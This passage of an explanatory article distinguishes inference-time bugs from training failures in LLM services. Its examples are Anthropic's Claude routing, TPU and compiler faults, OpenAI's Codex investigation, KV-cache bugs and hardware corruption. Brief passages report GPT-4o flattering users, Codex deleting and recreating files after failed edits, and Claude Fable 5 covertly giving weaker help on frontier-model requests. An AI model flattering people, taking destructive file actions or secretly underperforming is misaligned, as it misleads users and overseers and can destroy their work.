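| Could evaluation before release have shown it? | Only if the fault already existed and the test ran on the production setup | Yes, if a test measured the behaviour in question |
| What repairs it? | Correcting or rolling back software or settings, or replacing hardware | Retraining, or returning to earlier weights |
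| Can it return? | Yes, if someone removes the repair or changes the code around it | Yes, if later training recreates it |

The row on evaluation matters most in practice. The flattery was already in the weights that OpenAI tested before the update, so a suitable test could have caught it. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its launch process and decided to go ahead. Anthropic's bugs took effect with later changes to the serving software, so catching them would have required testing each new version.

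The two kinds of failure also recur in different ways. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a token-selection error on its TPUs. Engineers removed it the following August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and the removal exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. A training failure can't return through a code change like this while the old weights remain out of use, but it can return through further training. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, each with new post-training, and any such update could produce flattery again if the reward signals were similarly imbalanced.

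### Training-serving skew, then and now

Machine-learning engineers drew a related distinction years before the current chatbots. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to practice at Google, defines training-serving skew as a difference between a system's performance during training and during serving. This skew can arise because the training and serving programs handle data differently, because the data has changed since training, or because the model's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Only the first of these causes resembles an inference-time bug.

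The systems of that period did jobs such as filtering spam or ranking apps, using "features", which are properties of an item such as how many comments it has. Breck and colleagues explain that the code computing a feature for training was often flexible but slow, while engineers heavily optimised the code for live users, and the two versions were often inconsistent. Zinkevich's check was an early form of replay. The same example should get exactly the same result in training and in serving, and any discrepancy probably means an engineering error.

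Such faults could go unnoticed for a long time. Google's app store once used a data table that was six months out of date, and refreshing it raised the installation rate by 2%. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and concluded that the test for skew was perhaps the most important of their 28 tests and the least often implemented.

Numerical variation makes Zinkevich's standard of exactly equal results impractical for most large language models. A new form of skew also arises when these models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights according to the answers' scores. To save time, developers usually generate the answers with an inference engine such as vLLM and calculate the adjustments with separate training software. Both load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

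*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities exactly match those of the training software. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with vLLM generating the answers and once with VeXact. The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after 280 steps, and its score on problems from a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534. The two runs differed only in the mismatch between inference and training probabilities, so that mismatch caused the vLLM run's collapse.

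That Qwen model has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that in an ordinary model the two programs' scores differ by about as much as expected from bf16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model most differences are just as small, but a few are very large. A tiny discrepancy can change which sub-networks process a token, which then affects all the later layers.

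A model damaged in this way during training has a training failure, because its weights would give poor answers even on a correct engine. But the damage began with a discrepancy between two programs, possibly without faulty code in either. Replaying the finished model would show that the problem is in the weights, but not how it got there.

### Other reasons a system gets worse

Distribution shift means that the inputs have changed since training, because the world has changed or because different people are using the system for different purposes. Zinkevich counted this as a kind of skew. It is not an inference-time bug, since the weights and the serving stack may be working as before. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A model that was good at the earlier tasks could be bad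 at this one. Engineers can check for this by rerunning saved prompts from an earlier period. If the answers are as good as before, the change is probably in what people ask.

Attacks and misuse are also different from inference-time bugs. Someone who persuades a chatbot to give dangerous instructions is usually exploiting what the weights produce when the system runs correctly. An attacker who secretly alters the serving stack changes the system's outputs, but on purpose. The method of Karvonen and colleagues can detect both errors and tampering, but investigators would need other evidence, such as a log of who changed the software, to tell which one caused a statistical deviation.

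In an outage, users get an error message or no answer at all. In a silent error, the server accepts the request and returns a normal-looking response, so monitoring that only checks whether the service is running will miss it. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident notice for the Claude bugs, concerned silent errors. An outage in one component can cause a silent error in the whole system. If a chatbot's search tool stops working and the harness passes the model an empty result instead of an error, the model may answer from outdated knowledge, and the user has no sign that anything failed.

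## Documented faults in routing, token selection and hardware

The most detailed public account of inference-time bugs concerns Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, and by the end of the month the reports were frequent enough that Anthropic investigated. Its engineers found three bugs that overlapped in time.

| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Compiler bug |
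|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Repair | Corrected routing from 4 September | Change reversed by 2 September | Change reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

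Anthropic took time to work out what had gone wrong. Its first public summary, on 9 September, listed only two bugs. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. Even the final report gives two different dates for the code change that triggered the compiler bug.

### Short requests on long-context servers

From 5 August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent some ordinary short Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for the model's upcoming context window of one million tokens. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. These servers gave worse answers to short requests, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

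About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who used Claude through other companies were much less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

Sticky routing made the error worse for some users, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Suppose that 1,000 people each send ten messages in one conversation, and 16% of messages go to the wrong servers. If the router chose a server afresh for every message, about 825 people would get at least one reply from a wrong server, but most of them would get only one or two. If every conversation stayed on its first server, the same total of 1,600 misrouted messages would all come from 160 people, and the other 840 would be unaffected. Anthropic's routing was somewhere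 between these extremes, which helps to explain why some users complained that the model had become much worse while others saw no change.

Anthropic deployed corrected routing rules on 4 September. They reached all its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, and the company was still rolling them out on Bedrock when it published its report.

A routing fault can also cause visible errors, unlike the one in August 2025, when long-context servers returned normal-looking answers. In January 2026, mismatched settings on Anthropic's inference servers led its load balancer to spread traffic unevenly and overload some servers. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), users had about two hours of elevated error rates and degraded service over two incidents.

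### Characters from another language

Anthropic caused the corrupted output by deploying a faulty configuration on 25 August to the TPU servers behind its own service. An optimization meant to speed up token generation then occasionally assigned a high probability to a token that should have been very rare in that context. A Thai greeting, "สวัสดี", might appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in program code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

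Filters such as top-p don't prevent this, because they rely on the probabilities being right. In the earlier made-up example about the capital of Australia, top-p removed "teapot", which had a logit of 1. If a fault raised that logit to 7, the token's probability would rise from less than 1% to about 70%. Top-p would keep it, the engine would usually pick it, and the model would then have to continue an answer that began with "teapot". Anthropic found that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a stray word didn't necessarily ruin the whole reply.

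### How the compiler bug stayed hidden

The history of the compiler bug begins in December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which the engine should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround for this case.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude's next-token probabilities were computed in bf16, a low-precision 16-bit format, but the part of the TPU that processes lists of numbers works natively in the more precise fp32. The XLA compiler can therefore make a program faster by running some of its operations in fp32, and a setting that permits this is on by default. The extra precision doesn't harm a single calculation, but it can cause problems when two operations must identify the same token as the most probable and only one of them runs in fp32.

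An invented example with three tokens shows how. In bf16, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the format can store 20 and 20.125 but nothing in between.

| Token | Exact logit | In fp32 | In bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.05 | 20.05 | 20 |
| B | 20.03 | 20.03 | 20 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Token A has the highest score in an operation that uses fp32, but it ties with token B in one that uses bf16. The second operation may then select B if it breaks ties by position in the vocabulary.

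Such a disagreement can also remove a token altogether. A simple filter might first find the highest score, then keep every token that scores at least that much. If the first step runs in fp32, the highest score is A's 20.05. If the second step runs in bf16, A's score becomes 20, which is below the threshold, so the filter removes A. It removes B and C too, and the engine's output then depends on how the code handles an empty list.

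With the two precisions swapped, the highest score would be 20, and both A and B would pass. That would matter much less, because A and B are almost equally probable, at 49% and 48% under the exact logits. If the engine lost both, it would be left with C, at about 2%, or something worse.

By August 2025 Anthropic's engineers had traced the December problem to the compiler setting. The setting was meant to allow this mixing of precisions, though the engineers had earlier thought the problem was a compiler bug. They rewrote the token-selection code to avoid the mismatch and to better handle tokens right at the top-p limit. Believing they had solved the underlying problem, they also removed the workaround.

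The removal exposed a different fault, this one in the compiler itself. It was in an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the highest-scoring tokens quickly without sorting the whole list exactly. One way to do this is to divide the vocabulary into groups and keep only the highest-scoring token from each. This always keeps the highest-scoring token overall, but it can drop a weaker token that shares a group with a stronger one. Anthropic had accepted inaccuracies of this kind because they should affect only the least probable of the selected tokens, which rarely matter.

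On TPUs, however, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could drop the most probable token. A short test program that reproduced the fault gave correct results on ordinary processors. The December workaround had accidentally masked this bug. Because two unrelated defects could drop the top token, engineers who had fixed one had good reason to think they had solved the problem.

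After reversing the change, Anthropic switched to exact top-k. The exact method had once been too slow, but the engineers found during the investigation that it no longer was. They also moved some more operations to fp32 and worked with the XLA team on the compiler. The repair slightly changed the model's behaviour, since tokens close to the top-p limit may now fall on the other side of it. Anthropic advised that in rare cases users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

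### What happens when the top token is missing

The next table shows how the probabilities in the Australian example change if a fault drops "Canberra" before the engine applies top-p with a threshold of 0.99.

| Token | Working system | "Canberra" dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.845 | lost |
| Sydney | 0.114 | 0.710 |
| The | 0.026 | 0.158 |
| Melbourne | 0.015 | 0.096 |
| teapot | removed | 0.035 |

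The answer now opens with a wrong city about 81% of the time instead of 13%. At a temperature of zero, it would always open with "Sydney". Even "teapot" can be selected again, because the three tokens ranked above it have a combined probability of only 0.965, and top-p sampling adds tokens until the total reaches 0.99. A reply that opens with "The" may still be right, since the model can continue with "capital of Australia is Canberra" if the fault doesn't recur at the last word.

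The damage from a missing token depends on the alternatives. If a story could continue equally well with "walked", "went" or "ran", nobody will notice that one is missing. But if a line of code needs a closing bracket and the model assigns that bracket a 99.9% probability, any other choice is probably an error.

Longer outputs are also more likely to be affected. If a fault affects one token in a thousand, a 200-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one affected token. For a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens before it answers, the chance is over 99%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, because Anthropic hasn't published how often its bug occurred.

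Some engineers blamed the variety of Anthropic's hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether using three kinds of chip was worth the harm to development speed and customers' experience. His concern is fair for the corrupted output and the compiler bug, which both occurred on TPUs. Hardware variety explains less about the misrouting, which came from separating short requests from long ones and could also happen at a company with only one kind of chip.

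### The Codex investigation

OpenAI ran a similar search in the autumn of 2025 and found no comparable cause. Complaints about Codex had grown around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. The team saw no immediate sign of a problem in its own use of Codex or in its main statistics, but it assigned engineers to propose possible causes and test them one at a time. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), published on 31 October, attributes the complaints to a combination of changing behaviour and several smaller problems.

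The clearest bug was in constrained sampling, which blocks tokens that would break a required format. An error in OpenAI's version produced token sequences unlike those the model was trained on. OpenAI doesn't describe the error further, but a filter that wrongly blocks valid tokens could have this effect. The same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways, and training mostly uses one of them. If the filter blocks the usual token for a word, the model may have to spell the word out in smaller tokens. The text looks normal to a reader, but the model has to continue from a token sequence that was rare in training.

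The bug sometimes made Codex change language in the middle of an answer. In OpenAI's example, the model explains in English where a program calls a certain function, then switches to Korean to explain how to change the code if the user removes it. The Korean is coherent and continues the explanation, whereas the foreign characters in Anthropic's corrupted output had no place in the answer. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's percentages.

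Hardware also played a small part. OpenAI tested the model on each type of hardware in its fleet and found slightly worse results on some older machines. It also trained statistical models to predict how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on factors such as hardware type, time of day and software version. These gave some support to the finding, and OpenAI removed the older machines. It didn't say whether the machines had been calculating incorrectly or their software had rounded differently.

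A third problem came from compaction, in which Codex replaces a long conversation with the model's own summary of it. A growing share of sessions used this feature, and OpenAI confirmed in tests that results got worse with each compaction in a session. One reason is that a second compaction may summarize a text that is already a summary, so a detail left out the first time can't come back. OpenAI changed the software to avoid such summaries of summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate. Compaction is a deliberate feature of the harness, and part of this loss was a tradeoff for letting conversations continue at all.

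Other complaints concerned behavior the model had learned, which repairs to the inference engine would not have removed. When Codex failed to apply an edit to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and recreated it, so an interruption could leave the user with no file. It also retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits. OpenAI planned to correct the first behavior by improving future models, and to limit the riskiest sequences of edits in the meantime.

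The engineers also ruled out several possible causes. They compared the exact token IDs that reached the engine under software versions spanning several months and found two extra line breaks around the tool description, but further analysis showed no effect on performance. Tests of the web search feature and of two months of prompt changes also showed no decline. Users had been connecting Codex to more outside tools, which made their setups more complex, but OpenAI's tests mostly used simple setups.

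This evidence is weaker than Anthropic's report in one respect, because Anthropic could reverse a specific change and see specific symptoms stop, while OpenAI found several small effects and had no estimate of how much of the dissatisfaction they accounted for together. Still, OpenAI's investigation shows that a rise in complaints can have many causes at once, only some of them bugs.

### Wrong kernels and a broken switch

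In an older and far more obvious incident, ChatGPT began producing nonsensical sentences on 20 February 2024. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that an optimization had introduced a bug in the step where the system chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The inference kernels gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

A slightly wrong number at this step can badly damage the output because neighbouring numbers in a vocabulary needn't have related meanings. If token 5,000 is "river" and token 5,001 is "invoice", an error of one can turn a sensible sentence into nonsense. OpenAI identified the problem within seven minutes of announcing its investigation, and a little over seven hours later it reported that ChatGPT was working normally. Kernel bugs also cause less obvious failures. Gu and colleagues trace 24.5% of the silent errors they studied in vLLM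 and SGLang to such bugs.

ChatGPT's new router, which was supposed to assign each prompt to a suitable version of GPT-5, failed on the model's first day, 7 August 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* lists four versions (regular, mini, nano and pro) and an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of commission for "a chunk of the day", and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Willison (2025) reproduces the post.

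Anthropic's routing error sent requests for Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. OpenAI's router chose between models and modes of different ability, so each model may have been working correctly while users got worse answers than OpenAI intended. This is still an inference-time bug, because a fault in the serving stack led the system to use weights or settings that its operator would not have chosen for that prompt. Altman also announced changes to the router's rule for choosing between models. A poor decision rule is harder to classify than a broken switch, since the router might have been following its design. OpenAI published no figures for either problem, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the poor first impression.

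Public notices from the second half of 2026 are less informative. On 14 August OpenAI began investigating incomplete or malformed responses and unexpected content from GPT-5.6 Terra. According to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a third-party record of the incident, the problem lasted about 11 hours. The symptoms fit a fault in token selection, but they fit several other faults equally well. On 27 October OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation of a "potential issue" with three parts of its API. "Performance" can refer to speed as well as quality, so that notice alone is not evidence that answers got worse.

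### Memory that requests share

*KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 past bugs in how two open-source inference engines, vLLM (seven bugs) and SGLang (22), manage the KV cache, which stores a model's earlier calculations. The researchers reproduced all 29 and then found eight more that nobody had reported.

Since requests can share blocks of the cache, the engine must track which requests may read each block, which may write to it, and when it can be reused. A mistake in these records can direct a request to another request's data. The chip detects no error, because every block belongs to the same large area of memory that the engine reserved at the start, so the request continues with the wrong numbers.

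In one vLLM bug, two requests shared a block, meant to be read-only, that held the calculations for the words "It is". One request was about to store its next word, "job", in its own block, but the engine had moved that request's writing position back two places, so it wrote the data for "job" over the data for "is". The other request, and every later one that reused this opening, then read "job" instead of "is".

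A bug in SGLang let a new request overwrite calculations that the engine was still keeping for others. After a request finished, the engine was meant to save the block of calculations for "It is" so that later requests could reuse it. Instead, it marked the block as free and gave it to a request that began "I see". When a third request arrived with "It is", the engine followed the old record to that block and used the calculations for "I see". The user's screen would still have shown "It is", but the model would have been answering a partly different input.

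Engines can also read an unfilled cache block. When GPU memory runs short, vLLM can move older cache blocks to the computer's main memory and copy them back later. In one case it needed to restore the cache for the four words "I see my dog", but it copied back only the part for "my dog" and recorded all four words as ready. The model then used whatever numbers were already in the block meant for "I see". Nine of the 29 past bugs involved reading unfilled memory in this way.

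Cheong and colleagues didn't measure how many users these bugs affected, and many of them appear only when an operator combines particular features. But even a very rare mistake can matter in a large service. The internet company Cloudflare runs open models for its customers, with hundreds of requests sharing one cache. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* notes that at its volume of requests "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly". The company gave this as a reason for adding a safety check and did not report an actual mix-up.

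### Chips that calculate wrongly

A faulty chip can make an answer wrong even when all the software is correct. *TrainSDC* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a hardware fault producing an incorrect result without triggering any error signal. Many chips have error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair damaged data, but silent corruption gets past such protections, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). Google, Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek have drawn attention to the problem in training, where thousands of chips work together for weeks or months.

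The effect of a single wrong bit depends heavily on its position. In bf16, a 16-bit number format, a fault that flips the last bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, and the model will probably behave as before. If the fault flips the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's size, 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10^38. A value that large can make the other numbers the model adds to it negligible.

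Researchers study these faults by causing them on purpose. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes experiments that damaged data in the KV cache while models answered questions from ARC, a school science benchmark. The models lost little accuracy, from 0.23 points for a DeepSeek model to 0.78 for Microsoft's Phi. The cache generally withstood memory faults better than the weights did, although some layers were more sensitive than others.

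A likely reason for the difference is how long the damaged number stays in use. A wrong value in the cache usually affects one conversation, or a few if they share the block, while a wrong value in the weights is used for every answer from that server until someone reloads the model. In training, the damage can last even longer, because a faulty calculation may change the weights that developers later release. The error would then be a training failure, and replacing the chip would not remove it.

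*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) studies computation faults by disturbing individual chip instructions while a model runs. It separates silent corruption from errors that the hardware detects but can't correct, and estimates each model's vulnerability from the kinds of instruction it uses. Experiments like these measure how much harm a fault does once it has happened. To estimate how many bad answers users receive, one would also need to know how often such faults occur in working data centres, which only their operators can count.

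## Borderline cases: prompts, conversation memory, default settings and retraining

A routing error or a faulty chip is easy to classify once engineers have found it. The decline in Claude Code's quality in March and April 2026 is harder to classify, because only some of its three causes fit the definition of an inference-time bug. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, traces users' complaints about the coding agent to a lower default setting, a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. None of these changed the model's weights. All three affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

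### A lower default

Claude Code has an "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Code effort level and model selection* treats effort and model choice as separate decisions, so a user can change one without the other. The harness sends the effort level with each request.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users then waited so long for the model to finish reasoning that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March the company lowered the default to medium, which gave slightly worse results in its own tests but was much faster on most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, calling it "the wrong tradeoff".

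This was a poor product decision but not a bug, because Anthropic chose the setting and expected some loss of quality. It also announced the change. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that a dialog had told users about the new default and let them opt out. One user in that discussion hadn't noticed the change until the output got much worse, and lost about a day of work. But *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that people on the Pro versions of Cowork and the desktop app could not change the default.

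A deliberate change is not a bug, even when users aren't told about it. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the model would recognize requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. To a researcher, the resulting weak answer would have looked the same as one caused by a silent error. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported accusations of "secret sabotage". Anthropic then agreed to make the limits visible. It again said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026).

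An intended change can still contain a bug. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's report, one commenter claimed that Claude Code kept displaying "high" after the default changed to medium. If so, the display was faulty even though the new default was deliberate.

### Reasoning that kept disappearing

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so the model can use its earlier reasons for an edit on later turns. To save computation, Anthropic also caches the work of processing a conversation, but it drops the cache after a period of inactivity, so the next request has to process the whole conversation again.

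On 26 March engineers shipped a change to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it cleared reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block.

Suppose that a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a website's login page, and that each turn produces one block of reasoning:

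1. At 9:00 the model works out that the login page compares times from two different time zones.
2. At 9:15 it considers correcting the date function that the whole website shares. It decides against this because the billing code relies on the function's current behaviour, and corrects the login page alone.
3. The programmer returns at 10:30 and asks for a test. Claude Code clears the reasoning from turn 1, as its engineers intended.
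4. The programmer asks for a clearer error message. The reasoning from turn 2 is now gone too.
5. The programmer asks the model to remove duplicated code.

| Turn | Earlier reasoning available by design | Earlier reasoning available with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, after the break | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2, 3 and 4 | 4 |

The middle column shows the case where reasoning 1 stayed cleared after the break. At turn 5, the model still has the programmer's messages, its own replies and the edited files. These show that the login page has its own date calculation, but not why. Moving that calculation into the shared function looks like a sensible way to remove the duplication, but it would break the billing code.

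The loss was worse if the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool. That message started a new turn, so even the reasoning for the current task disappeared.

The clearing also required extra computation. Anthropic's *Context editing*, the developer documentation for this feature, explains that removing a block of reasoning makes the cache unusable from that point on. The servers therefore had to reprocess much of the conversation at each turn, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

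This was clearly a bug, but only because the engineers had not meant the software to behave that way. By default, Opus 4.1 and earlier models keep only the last turn's reasoning, while Opus 4.5 and later models keep all of it. Nearly the same loss of reasoning is therefore normal in the earlier models and a fault in the later ones. Codex's compaction also discards parts of a conversation on purpose.

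The caching bug was in the harness, which is part of the serving stack under the broad definition used here, so it counts as an inference-time bug. Anthropic wrote that its "inference layer" was unaffected, which is accurate under a narrower definition, since the engine correctly processed the shortened history it received.

It still matters which layer had the fault, because a replay would reveal this fault only if it started from the complete history. That history still existed because the program on the user's computer keeps everything, and the servers remove the reasoning only after a request arrives.

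Anthropic called sessions left idle for an hour a "corner case". Willison (2026) disagreed. He had 11 such sessions open as he wrote, and estimated that he spent more time in sessions like these than in new ones.

### An instruction to write less

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at length. Anthropic found that this helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten the output, engineers added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. They had tested the line for several weeks and seen no drop in evaluation scores.

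During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April and concluded that, combined with other prompt changes, it had hurt coding quality, but didn't explain how. One possibility is that the text between tool calls serves as working notes, since everything the model writes becomes input for its next tokens.

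In this case the software inserted the line exactly as written, and the weights processed it correctly. But unlike with the lower default, Anthropic had not expected the loss.

| | Lower default effort | Repeated clearing of reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the software do what its engineers specified? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did Anthropic expect worse results? | Yes, slightly | No | No |
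| How did Anthropic repair it? | It restored the old default | It corrected the code | It deleted the line |

The MIT classification of intent depends on the second row, so it would label the lower effort intentional and both the length limit and the clearing bug unintentional. The definition of a bug depends on the first row, so the length limit, like the lower effort, is not a bug. An "unintentional" label in the MIT database is therefore not enough to identify a bug.

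There is still a good argument for calling the length limit a bug. If a programmer types a wrong formula, the computer runs it exactly as written, and people still call it a bug because the formula doesn't do what the programmer wanted. A system prompt is also a set of instructions, and this one didn't produce what Anthropic wanted, which was shorter answers of the same quality. But if an unexpected bad result were enough, every disappointing product decision would be a bug, including the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. If the team had put in writing beforehand that no coding score could fall, the prompt would have violated that requirement, and "bug" would be a fair description.

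The line was added because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but it also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which may not have needed it. Anthropic has since told its engineers to restrict model-specific changes to the model they are meant for. If that was the intention from the start, sending the line to the older models was an ordinary bug.

### Whether users should care

These distinctions mattered little to many users. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 3%, because Anthropic's comes from one evaluation of one prompt line, while Kennedy's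 team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks in its own work.

Hacker News commenter 8note pointed out that hidden changes of this kind can lower quality without breaking a promise not to change the model. This is a strong objection to any company that offers such a promise as reassurance, because customers pay for answers, and all three changes made the answers worse without changing the weights.

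However, the distinction determines the remedy. Anthropic planned to improve its automated code review, which could catch a mistake like the repeated clearing. Another commenter, lherron, replied that two of the three problems were deliberate choices and no code review would have stopped them. A lower default needs a clear notice and an easy way to opt out, and a new prompt line needs broader evaluations before release. Anthropic promised such evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

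Anthropic made the model, the harness and all three decisions, so the distinction matters less for responsibility here than it would if one company had trained the model and another served it. In that case, the developer would be responsible for the weights, and the provider for a faulty inference engine or a badly chosen setting.

Outsiders also can't easily check what a company intended. Nolan described an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD, which found that from late February Claude Code read fewer files before editing and needed more correction, and linked this to shallower reasoning. Cherny answered that Anthropic had only hidden the reasoning from view. That could explain why saved sessions showed less reasoning, but not why the model read fewer files. The analyst, posting on Hacker News as noxa, alleged that Anthropic was secretly reducing reasoning according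 to load. Anthropic denies that it degrades its models on purpose. If the allegation were true, the decline would be a concealed policy rather than a bug, and only the company has the records to settle the question.

### Quantized models under the same name

A provider of an open model can quantize it, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. If the coarser format keeps only multiples of 0.1, the weights 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3, and nobody can recover the originals from the stored values. Providers often keep the model's name even though the weights have changed, and researchers disagree about whether it is still the same model.

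*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats undisclosed quantization as model substitution, in which a provider tries to pass off a cheaper model as the advertised one. Yet the quantized models in its tests scored nearly the same as the originals on standard benchmarks, so an auditor with a limited budget could hardly tell them apart. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls the same practice a "same-weights cheat", which implies the weights have not really changed.

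Methods for identifying models give conflicting answers on whether a quantized version counts as the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that fingerprinting, which recognizes a model by patterns in its output, fails to detect quantized substitutes. By that standard, the original and quantized versions are the same model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found that test prompts could distinguish the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a small Qwen model, although success depended on the prompts and the model.

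The number of queries needed also depends on how many requests reach the quantized version. If half of them do, and each of these has a one-in-five chance of revealing the difference, the paper's formula gives about 30 queries for a 95% chance of detection. If only one request in twenty reaches the quantized version, the number rises to about 300.

When looking for bugs, it is best to treat numerical precision as part of what the provider promises. If a provider advertises an 8-bit version, the correct output is whatever those 8-bit weights produce when the software runs them properly. If it advertises only the model's name, customers can reasonably expect the format the developer released. A provider that secretly uses 4 bits may be misleading its customers, but its software has no bug.

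Quantization can also go wrong by accident. In the example above, the format might store 0.3 as the whole number 3 and a scale of 0.1. If the engine reads the scale as 0.2, the weight becomes 0.6. This error is an inference-time bug under any convention, because nobody intended it. The same is true if the software quantizes a sensitive layer that its engineers meant to leave in 16 bits.

### When a mismatch enters the weights

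In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers that an inference engine generates, so a problem in the engine can damage the model's weights. This can happen when the engine and the training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, as described earlier.

For each token in an answer, let $q$ be the probability that the engine gave it and $p$ the probability that the training software calculates. The importance ratio compares them:

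$$k = \frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose the engine gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, while the training software gives them 60% and 40%. In 100 samples, each token appears about 50 times, but the training software's probabilities imply about 60 and 40. Multiplying the adjustments for the first token by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and those for the second by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 restores the 60 to 40 balance.

Most real differences are far smaller, but a few are large enough to change the text. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives an example from a Qwen model answering a mathematics problem. After "The problem states", the engine produced "that", while the training software assigned a probability of about 56% to a colon and a line break.

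Such mismatches can push the weights in the wrong direction. During the first ten steps of one run with vLLM, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction from the one in which their scores should have moved them. With VeXact, the engine whose probabilities exactly match the training software's, every token's probability moved in the right direction.

The errors can build up because each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced. In a longer experiment with a small Qwen model, the VeXact run kept a training reward of about 0.93. In a vLLM run, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after about step 1,665. The training software recalculated the probabilities of the sampled tokens in that run. When it used the engine's own probabilities instead, the reward still dropped to about 0.4.

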